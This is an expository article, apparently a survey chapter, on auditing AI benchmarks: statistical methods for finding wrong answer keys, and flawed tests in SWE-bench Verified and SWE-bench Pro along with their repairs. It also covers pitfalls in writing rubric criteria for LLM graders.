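
Truong and colleagues derive their tests from the common practice of summarizing a model with one average score. If that average captures all the information in the results about a model's ability, then every question must follow the curve above with the same positive a, a special case called the Rasch model. The chance of success on every question then rises with the same θ, so no two questions can be negatively correlated across models. A question that tends to correlate negatively with the others violates this assumption and is worth checking.

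They compute three statistics for each question. The first is the item-total correlation. The second is the question's average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions. This correlation assumes that each right-or-wrong result comes from a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale, and estimates how closely the scales behind two questions are correlated. The third, item scalability, adds up the question's covariances with all the others and compares the total with what chance would produce.

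The team used the tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models per benchmark. The nine included GSM8K, three sets of medical questions, a collection of Thai exams and AIR-Bench, a safety test. Two medical professionals read the medical questions, a native speaker read the Thai ones, and one of AIR-Bench's creators read its questions. The method did best on one benchmark, where the reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 questions (84%). On GSM8K, they also found 16 faulty questions that the earlier revision had missed.

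None of the three statistics flagged all the known faults in GSM8K, and each flagged a somewhat different set. The statistics also do not show what is wrong with a question. For example, one AIR-Bench prompt uses slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better on this test of stereotyping than models that understood the request. The prompt's wording caused this pattern, which resembles the one a wrong key produces.

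A sound question can also look suspicious if the benchmark mixes conflicting abilities, as WMDP did with reasoning and safety. Truong and colleagues therefore use the statistics only to choose which questions experts review. They recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, because similar models add little information.

### Testing whether strong models ever reach the key

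The two-parameter curve fits a wrong key imperfectly. It runs all the way from 0% to 100%, whereas weak models might match a wrong key about a quarter of the time by guessing and strong models almost never. Land and Bikel, who work at the AI company Writer, use a four-parameter version:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance for a very weak model and d is the chance for an arbitrarily strong one. A sound question should have a d near 1, however hard it is. If the key is wrong, d should be near 0. Direct estimates of d were sometimes unstable, so Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compare the fits:

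Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

The symbol ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve makes the observed answers more probable. A positive Δℓ means the models' answers are more probable under the assumption that even a perfect model would fail to match the key.

The study used answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Three of these test factual knowledge and mathematics, and the other four test whether a model can pick the better of several responses. Most of the questions flagged as possibly having wrong answer keys were in those four. In the part of RM-Bench that pairs a short correct response with a detailed flawed one, the method flagged 32% of the questions, compared with under 1% in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. One flagged reference answer, on business etiquette in Japan, claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

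Of the 200 questions with the highest Δℓ, 95% had a wrong label, excluding questions where the choice was a matter of taste. Ranking questions by low discrimination (a) in the two-parameter model gave 72.5%. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key gave 91.5%, so an auditor without the statistical software can do almost as well for the top-ranked questions. The method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of them had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the questions it did not flag.

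These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which decided which labels were wrong after reading arguments for both sides written by strong models. Taking GPT-5.4 out of the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking of suspect labels, but that does not rule out a bias common to all strong models. Truong and colleagues report a lower figure, 84%, from a different set of benchmarks, but people did the checking.

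The method also becomes less accurate with fewer models. With half the panel, 97% of the top 100 suspects were still mislabelled. The figure fell to 85% with 15 models and to 71% with seven, which was slightly worse than a simple count of disagreements.

### When every model disputes the key

All of these statistics require that some models match the key and others don't. If every model misses a question, its scores are all zero and can't be correlated with anything. Land and Bikel excluded 27 such questions from the analysis and read them by hand. For an auditor with few models, though, unanimous disagreement with the key can be the most useful signal.

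Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this signal on MMLU in a preprint of December 1, 2026. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six are unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option from the models on the second.

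One of the disputed questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises domestic spending by as much as it lowers net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of the 69 disputes, but 29 of the errors were new, two years after a team of experts had reviewed the benchmark. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 cases. An auditor who relied on unanimous disagreement alone would have missed the other 51 known errors, or 60%.

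When many models miss a question, the answer key is more likely to be wrong if they chose the same alternative. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models it tested got wrong, and in most such cases the key was right and the question was just hard. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of these the key was wrong or several options were correct.

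*From Small to Large*, a medical study published in November 2026, used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of 612 questions without showing it how twelve other models had answered them. Claude faulted 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed (61%), 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed (13%), and none of the 60 it judged from the set that every model had answered correctly. Of the 60 disputed questions it faulted, only four had wrong keys and two had outdated ones, while 15 had an equally good alternative answer and 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. No clinician had confirmed these verdicts when the study was published.

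Tests of image understanding show a similar pattern. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures that ten people each answered. At most three of the ten gave the official answer on 13% of all questions, and on 53% of the questions that every model failed. Difficulty for models is not enough to predict bad labels, though. The makers of AdVQA kept questions because they had fooled models. The researchers expected it to have more disputed answers than VQA v2, but it had fewer.

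### Models that make the same mistake

Models learn from overlapping data and often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked at three models on MMStar, another test with images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. The study found 134 questions on which all usable answers agreed with each other but not with the key, and it treats them only as candidates for review.

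Whether a unanimous dispute points to a bad key depends on how often the models err together. Let w be the share of wrong keys, u the chance that all the models give the right answer when the key is wrong, and e the chance that they all give the same wrong answer when the key is right. The probability that a disputed key is wrong is

wu / (wu + (1 − w)e)

In an invented example, 5% of a test's keys are wrong. If models find the test easy, 60% of the wrong keys (u) and 0.2% of the correct ones (e) might be disputed, so 94% of the disputed keys would be wrong. On a much harder test, u might be 30% and e 10%, and only 14% of the disputed keys would be wrong. Yue and Vance's result on MMLU, where strong models find most questions easy, may therefore not carry over to tests at the limit of what models can do.

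Results from medicine suggest that the difference is real. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) generated eight answers to each question. When all eight agreed, the shared answer was wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions, and 79.0% of the time on the expert-level MedXpertQA. Faulty keys may explain some of these cases, but the unanimous errors on MedXpertQA cover about 23% of the test, and so many keys are unlikely to be wrong.

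Answer patterns have raised both true and false alarms about GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models unanimously gave answers marked wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA problems. Two of the six answers were correct but in a form the grader did not expect. Others came from a shared assumption. In one, all four linked an absorption line to hydrogen and answered accordingly, but the reference answer was the cold atomic gas between stars. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious GPQA questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong key in only one. Land and Bikel's method flagged six GPQA questions. They count these as false alarms because strong models seemed to have chosen a plausible but wrong option, but they assumed that GPQA's keys were right and did not have specialists check them.

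Models can also share an error because they all received the same faulty input. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems searched excerpts from company filings, chosen by a common rule, for the financial limits that lenders set on borrowers. Models from two companies then read a sample of the full filings and found limits that all four systems had missed, in an estimated 3.7% of filings. No measure of agreement could have revealed these omissions, because the four outputs looked the same as a correct unanimous "none".

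Outside evidence helps to tell a mistake the models share from an error in the answer key. *Unanimously Wrong* asked the models again after giving them documents that argued against their answer. Across three medical benchmarks, the models abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong unanimous answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of their correct ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate, without any documents, changed none of 746 answers. The models kept most of their wrong answers even with the documents, so an auditor still needs a textbook, an original source or a specialist to settle a dispute.

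### Models that have memorised the key

The statistics can also miss a wrong key. If strong models have seen a benchmark's answers in training, they may reproduce the wrong key, which makes the question look sound. In the table above, the 90% and 80% models would then get a 1 for the question with the wrong key, and its correlation with the overall scores would turn positive. If even one model has memorised the key, the models' answers are no longer unanimous.

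Wrong keys can also help auditors look for memorisation. A model that knows the subject should do badly on questions with wrong keys, so if it does unusually well, it may have memorised the answers. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in MMLU's professional law and formal logic sections as on the sound ones, and suggested that the models had seen those questions in training.

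Land and Bikel found a more striking case among reward models, which developers use to score responses during training. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect labels in the benchmarks of preferred responses, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data included about 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. Its developers may also have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, or it may apply the same faulty rules that produced the labels. Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone which explanation is correct.

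### Repairing an expert-level exam

Response patterns are least dependable on very hard tests, which are also the hardest for people to check. Specialists wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to challenge the strongest models. Like FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, the exam has needed repair since its release. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a repair by Alibaba researchers, including the team that makes the Qwen models.

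They first checked every question as written. Outside specialists judged the problem, final answer and worked solution, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts compared the evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections that kept what the question was meant to test. Internal experts then chose between the proposals or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions.

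That number includes more than wrong keys, since ten of the 19 kinds of defect the team recorded concern the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. The change in scores gives a better idea of how many keys were wrong. After the repairs, eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up roughly a quarter of the set.

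Some of the gain could be circular. The models' attempts were part of the evidence for the repairs, so a corrected key may be biased towards the answer that models tend to give. Experts always made the final decision, which limits this risk but does not remove it.

The team could neither confirm nor repair the remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam. Some depend on unstated assumptions, some need a specialist the team did not have, and the experts disagreed on others. Zhai and colleagues kept these questions in the release, each with a note on why it is uncertain and what expertise might resolve it.

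## Automated tests that fail good work or pass bad work

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so coding benchmarks rarely compare a model's work with a single reference answer. Instead, they run tests, which are short programs that call the repaired code and check how it behaves. A test may fail a good repair because it requires something that wasn't in the instructions, or pass a bad one because it checks too little. Auditors have looked for both faults in SWE-bench and its successors since 2024. Their figures range from a few percent to two-thirds of the tasks, largely because they examined different samples and counted different things.

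### How hidden tests score a code change

A SWE-bench agent receives an issue, which is a problem report from a software project. The project's developers resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that they merged into the main code. The pull request contained a fix, which the benchmark keeps as a reference solution, and new or edited tests. The agent doesn't see the fix or the tests.

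The grader runs two groups of tests on the agent's patch. Fail-to-pass tests check the repair, and they failed before the developers' changes and passed after them. Pass-to-pass tests check existing features, and they passed both before and after the changes. The patch has to pass every test in both groups, so one unreasonable test can fail a good patch.

Developers mostly write such tests to confirm that their own repair works, so the tests may reject other repairs that also work. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. A date-entry form crashed when someone submitted an absurdly large year, and the only request in the issue was to stop the crash. The hidden test requires the form to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns whatever the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails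 the test.

### The 2024 review that produced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI noticed in 2024 that some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user had found that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see.

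The company worked with SWE-bench's makers and hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks, chosen at random. Three developers independently gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how vague the issue was and one for whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. The team kept the harshest of the three ratings, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. The team removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults.

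The harshest-rating rule raises these percentages. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, the three together would remove 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them. OpenAI accepted losing some sound tasks because it wanted to be confident in those that remained. About 540 tasks passed. The team selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from these by keeping as many as it could of those that would take a developer over an hour and drawing the rest at random.

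With the best openly available scaffold, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the Verified set. The Verified set has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### The problems that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown. The company had run its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they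 reported. The reviewers found material defects in 59.4% of these problems.

| Defect | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details that the issue leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests demand features that the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the most common defect. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's structure, and the task is to make these diagrams show type hints, which label the kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent gives its function a different name, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file, even if the agent's diagrams are correct.

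The second defect appears in a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but the issue reports that the function misses it. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others, and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The task description mentions only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three faults. OpenAI saw models fix the fault described and then fail the tests for the other two.

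Neither 59.4% nor any simple conversion of it gives the defect rate of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and an unfair test is itself a reason for a model to fail, so the sample should contain far more defects than the benchmark as a whole. Dividing the 82 defective problems by all 500 gives 16.4%, but this assumes that the 362 problems nobody reviewed are all sound. If a share r of those is defective, the true rate is

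(82 + 362r) / 500

which comes to 20% if r is 5% and 24% if r is 10%. The audit provides no estimate of r, and it is unlikely to be zero. A model can satisfy an unreasonable test by luck, by following the project's habits, or because it remembers the original repair from its training data. A test that checks too little would also tend to keep a problem out of the sample, because models would pass it. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 39 studies and other sources, conclude that OpenAI's sample is informative about how tests go wrong, but that only a representative sample could show how often.

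Aggarwal and Hu avoided the sampling problem by examining all 500 tasks, though they looked only for overly strict tests and used only AI judges. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's issue and tests, and asked whether the tests would pass every correct repair by competent developers who had read the issue but not the tests. Both models rated the tests too strict in 117 tasks, or 23%.

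The judges make mistakes, but these can be allowed for. If p is the true share of overly strict tasks, r the share of those that the judges catch, and q the share of sound tasks that they wrongly flag, then the flagged share is f = pr + (1 − p)q, and so

p = (f − q) / (r − q)

The judges caught 89% of the tasks already known to be strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be sound. With f at 23.4%, p is again about 23%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. The judges may well do worse on borderline tasks, because the known tasks were clear cases. All three of the 2024 reviewers had approved the sound ones, and at least 90% of the leading agents had solved them.

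Agents' results support the flags. The 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen the strict requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests, which would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission. Some of that gain probably comes from the fact that loosening any test lets more patches pass, since 29% of comparable patches on unflagged tasks also passed when Claude had to loosen their tests. Even so, the share of defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified is probably well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025.

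### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after the February audit, in part because models could recite some of its solutions from memory. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each issue in SWE-bench Pro came with added written requirements and the names and forms of any new functions, which should have prevented faults like the one in the Pylint task.

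In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the new benchmark, on which the best models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then examined the flagged tasks:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often settles what a vague instruction means. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark).
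- Five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken (34.1%).

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30% and sorts the faults into four types. Overly strict tests enforce details that the instructions leave open. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and nobody could reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass. Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers often chose several types for one task, and their choices overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases the agents had categorised. The two groups differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

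Nobody rechecked the 445 unflagged tasks, so the 27.4% and 34.1% figures omit any faults that the filter missed. Aggarwal and Hu's judges, who read all 731 tasks, flagged 35% for overly strict tests alone. That figure is less certain than the one for SWE-bench Verified because Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-bench Pro tasks that they knew to be sound, so they could not measure false alarms.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If the engineers' count is right, it passed at least 105. It may have guessed the unstated details or memorized them, or the tests may have been too weak to catch its mistakes.

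OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. It now wants experienced developers to write purpose-built benchmarks, because issues and pull requests come out of long conversations between people and do not divide neatly into a task and a test.

Two months before OpenAI's audit, Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, measured how often SWE-bench Pro's tests misjudged individual patches. According to VentureBeat, it took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them three times, and asked an AI judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% on DeepSWE. At these rates, a system that made no mistakes would score only 76% on SWE-bench Pro. But the sample was small and the best models soon scored above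 76%, so the tests probably reject a smaller share of those models' correct patches. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the comparison.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark.

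| Main defect | Effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | Good work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Good work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | Good work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
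| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |

This 66% is more than twice OpenAI's figure mainly because it includes 247 tasks with faults in the grading software or environment. Most of the repairs in that group changed only how the tests ran. For example, some ran only the relevant tests because running the whole project's tests had sometimes exceeded the memory or time limit. Such repairs are sensible, but they do not prove that the tasks had been failing good patches. Excluding that group and the miscellaneous one leaves 212 tasks, or 29%. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two audits may not have picked the same tasks.

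A task from vuls, a security scanner, failed good work. The instructions told agents to use the name of an application's folder when no other name was available. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the developers' fix removed the ".app" ending, a step the instructions didn't mention. A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, could pass bad work. The task was to build a cache, a store of recently used data, but the tests covered only error cases. A cache that never saved or found anything would have passed.

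Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that AI agents and a human auditor had reported. They added missing requirements to the instructions but never changed the tests to match. If the tests were at fault, they discarded the task. For each repair, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution wrote a patch from the new instructions alone. The team kept the repair only if that patch passed the hidden tests.

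On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 87.2%. The near-perfect score suggests that few of the remaining tasks fail good work. It doesn't show how much faulty tasks had lowered earlier models' scores, because the models tested here are newer and some of the hardest tasks may have been discarded. Spelling out what the tests check also changes the task, as Wu and colleagues note about SWE-bench Pro's original requirements.

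### Patches that pass but are wrong

Most of these audits started from models' failures, but a test that accepts bad work produces no failure to investigate. Auditors look for such tests by running additional tests on patches that have already passed.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks a feature covered by another file. They ran each project's full test suite on 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed.

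They then had a language model write tests on which a patch and the reference solution would behave differently, and it succeeded for 260 patches (29.6%). One of these patches addressed a SymPy bug. When automatic evaluation was off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates wrongly produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also let through coordinates that really are imaginary.

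A difference in behaviour is not always an error, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and found 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide on the other 51. Counting only the 22 as wrong, they estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were incorrect and that this had raised the agents' scores by about six points. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

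*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identified 169 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Some passed because the tests were too weak. One task, from the charting library Seaborn, was to make a function handle missing values in its x and y data. The only test had values missing from both lists. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately, so it passed the test but stopped with an error if only one list had gaps. Other wrong patches passed because the grading software misread the log of test results. When a test's entry ran over two lines, the software could mistake a comment for the test's name. Correcting this fault alone exposed 79 wrong patches.

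*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write patches that were deliberately wrong but still passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, or about 20%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of those rejections are questionable. When the team inspected its new tests, it found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict and required details of the reference solution. It corrected them before calculating these results. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the rejections to 1,683, or 15%. The study's leading example is also debatable. It involves a Django issue requesting a new way to pass a database password to another program. The strengthened test uses passwords that are numbers instead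 of text, and it rejects 25 patches that do not convert them to text. The developers' own fix converts them, but this was not part of the request, so an auditor could reasonably call the test too strict.

Wu and colleagues point out that running additional tests on a fixed set of patches can never raise the score, because each patch still has to pass the old tests. So a lower score isn't evidence that the new tests are better. An auditor has to check how many bad patches the new tests catch and how many good ones they reject.

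The tests in SWE-bench Verified may make both errors, failing good work and passing bad work, at high rates. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the top agents' scores by about 7 to 12 percentage points, while the stricter tests in SWE-ABS would lower them by about 15 on average. The original scores could therefore be roughly right overall while many of the verdicts on individual solutions are wrong.

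### What project maintainers would accept

In real projects, a patch is good enough if the maintainers, the developers who look after the code, would accept it. In a study published in March 2026, METR (2026) had four active maintainers review patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the automated tests, and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches were human. The AI models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

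The projects had accepted all 47 human patches years earlier, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR uses this 68% as the baseline, the best result one could expect from such strict and variable reviewers. It divides every acceptance rate by the baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated ones (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the automated tests, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their patches, or 33% after the adjustment.

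Dividing by the baseline is correct only if the maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad ones, the true share of good AI patches is lower than this calculation gives. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are already part of their projects. That could have raised the baseline and made the models look worse by comparison.

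The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. If the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can repair a reported fault, only the patches that do not work are false passes. A company that wants to use the code without further editing would count the badly written ones too. Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were about half their scores on the automated tests, so small complaints about style do not explain the whole gap.

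METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. The study covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap may reflect that reviewer's standards. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, but this evidence disappeared when it included only models that were the best available at release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that later models might perform differently.

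### Why METR found so few false fails

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 rejected patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found faults in 82 of 138 problems. These results are compatible because the two groups measured different things.

OpenAI's engineers judged whether a problem's tests or description were unfair, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch deserved to pass. If a wrong patch failed an unfair test, OpenAI would record a defective problem, but METR would record that the test's verdict was correct.

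The share of failures caused by bad tests also depends on how strong the models are. Suppose that 80 of 500 problems have tests that reject every patch, good or bad, and that the other tests are perfect. A model that writes a correct patch for half of the problems will fail 290, but only 40 of those failures (14%) will be correct patches that the tests rejected. A model that is right 95% of the time will fail 101, and 76 of those (75%) will be correct patches. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model had failed repeatedly, where unfair tests should be common. METR's study included models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose patches are more likely to have failed because they were wrong.

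METR's sample was also small, and not random, since the 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even if the 27 issues had been a random sample, one false fail among them would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 18%.

OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject patches that work, whereas METR asked whether a maintainer would merge them. If the tests reject a patch that works but is too untidy to merge, that result is wrong by OpenAI's standard but fair by METR's.

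## Writing and checking rubric criteria

Evaluators can test code by running it, but for open-ended work such as medical advice or a legal memo, they write a rubric and have a person or an LLM judge apply it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, where the grader makes one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, where the grader scores each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. Atomic rubrics list narrow requirements, each of which the response either meets or doesn't. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, uses atomic rubrics written by physicians, with separate criteria for each question.

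### How criteria become a score

Each HealthBench criterion carries points, positive for something a good response does and negative for something harmful or misleading. As Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, describe the scoring, a grader decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, adds up the points of those it meets, and divides by the total of all the positive points. If w is a criterion's points and v is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

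score = Σ w·v / Σ max(w, 0)

In an invented example, someone asks what to do about a sudden, severe headache:

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises emergency care at once | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Lists other warning signs | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Met | Met |
| Presents one diagnosis as certain | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 6/20 = 30% | 10/20 = 50% |

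Now suppose the rubric's author adds a fifth criterion, "Tells the person not to delay getting urgent help", which repeats the first in different words and is worth another 10 points. Response A rises to 16/30, or 53%, and response B falls to 10/30, or 33%, so the ranking reverses although neither response has changed. Raising the first criterion to 20 points would have had the same effect. If emergency care deserves that much weight, the author should assign it through a single criterion, so that reviewers can see the weight and question it.

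The denominator includes only positive points, so a response earns nothing for avoiding a fault, and its score can fall below zero. A response that met only the fourth criterion would score −40%.

### Five checks on a criterion's wording

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, checks every criterion for five properties. The table gives a faulty criterion and a repair for each property. Three of the faulty criteria come from the study, and the rest are invented.

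| Check | Faulty criterion | Repaired criterion |
|---|---|---|
| It covers one behaviour only | "Response is helpful, accurate, and safe." | Three separate criteria, one for each quality |
| It does not contradict itself | Gives only the final amount and shows every step of the calculation. | States the final amount in the first sentence. |
| A grader can observe it in the response | Gives the shop's correct return period. | States that customers have 30 days to return electronics. |
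| It is concrete enough to apply | "Shows good reasoning ability." | Names the assumptions on which its conclusion depends. |
| Its scope is clear | "Response provides complete executable code." | If the prompt asks for code, provides complete code that runs. |

If a criterion requires three things and a response does only two, neither "met" nor "not met" is right, and graders will differ. The return-period criterion fails because a grader who does not know the shop's policy has to guess. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) is especially strict in requiring every criterion to contain the facts it checks, because its grader sees only the response and one criterion, not the task.

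Repairing a criterion can introduce a new fault. Roy and colleagues replace "Shows good reasoning ability" with a criterion about identifying assumptions, deriving intermediate steps and drawing valid conclusions, which is concrete but covers three behaviours. Their repaired code criterion gives a score of zero when the prompt doesn't ask for code. This is harmless when a judge compares two responses to the same prompt, because both get zero. But if the evaluator reports the score itself, the response loses points for omitting unrequested code, so it would be better to leave the criterion out of the total.

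The study had three language models vote on whether each criterion passed five checks. Criteria from AutoRule, an automatic rubric generator, passed only 2.1 of the five on average. One AutoRule criterion requires secure code with error handling, meaningful variables, platform-specific optimisations and the best practices of the relevant framework.

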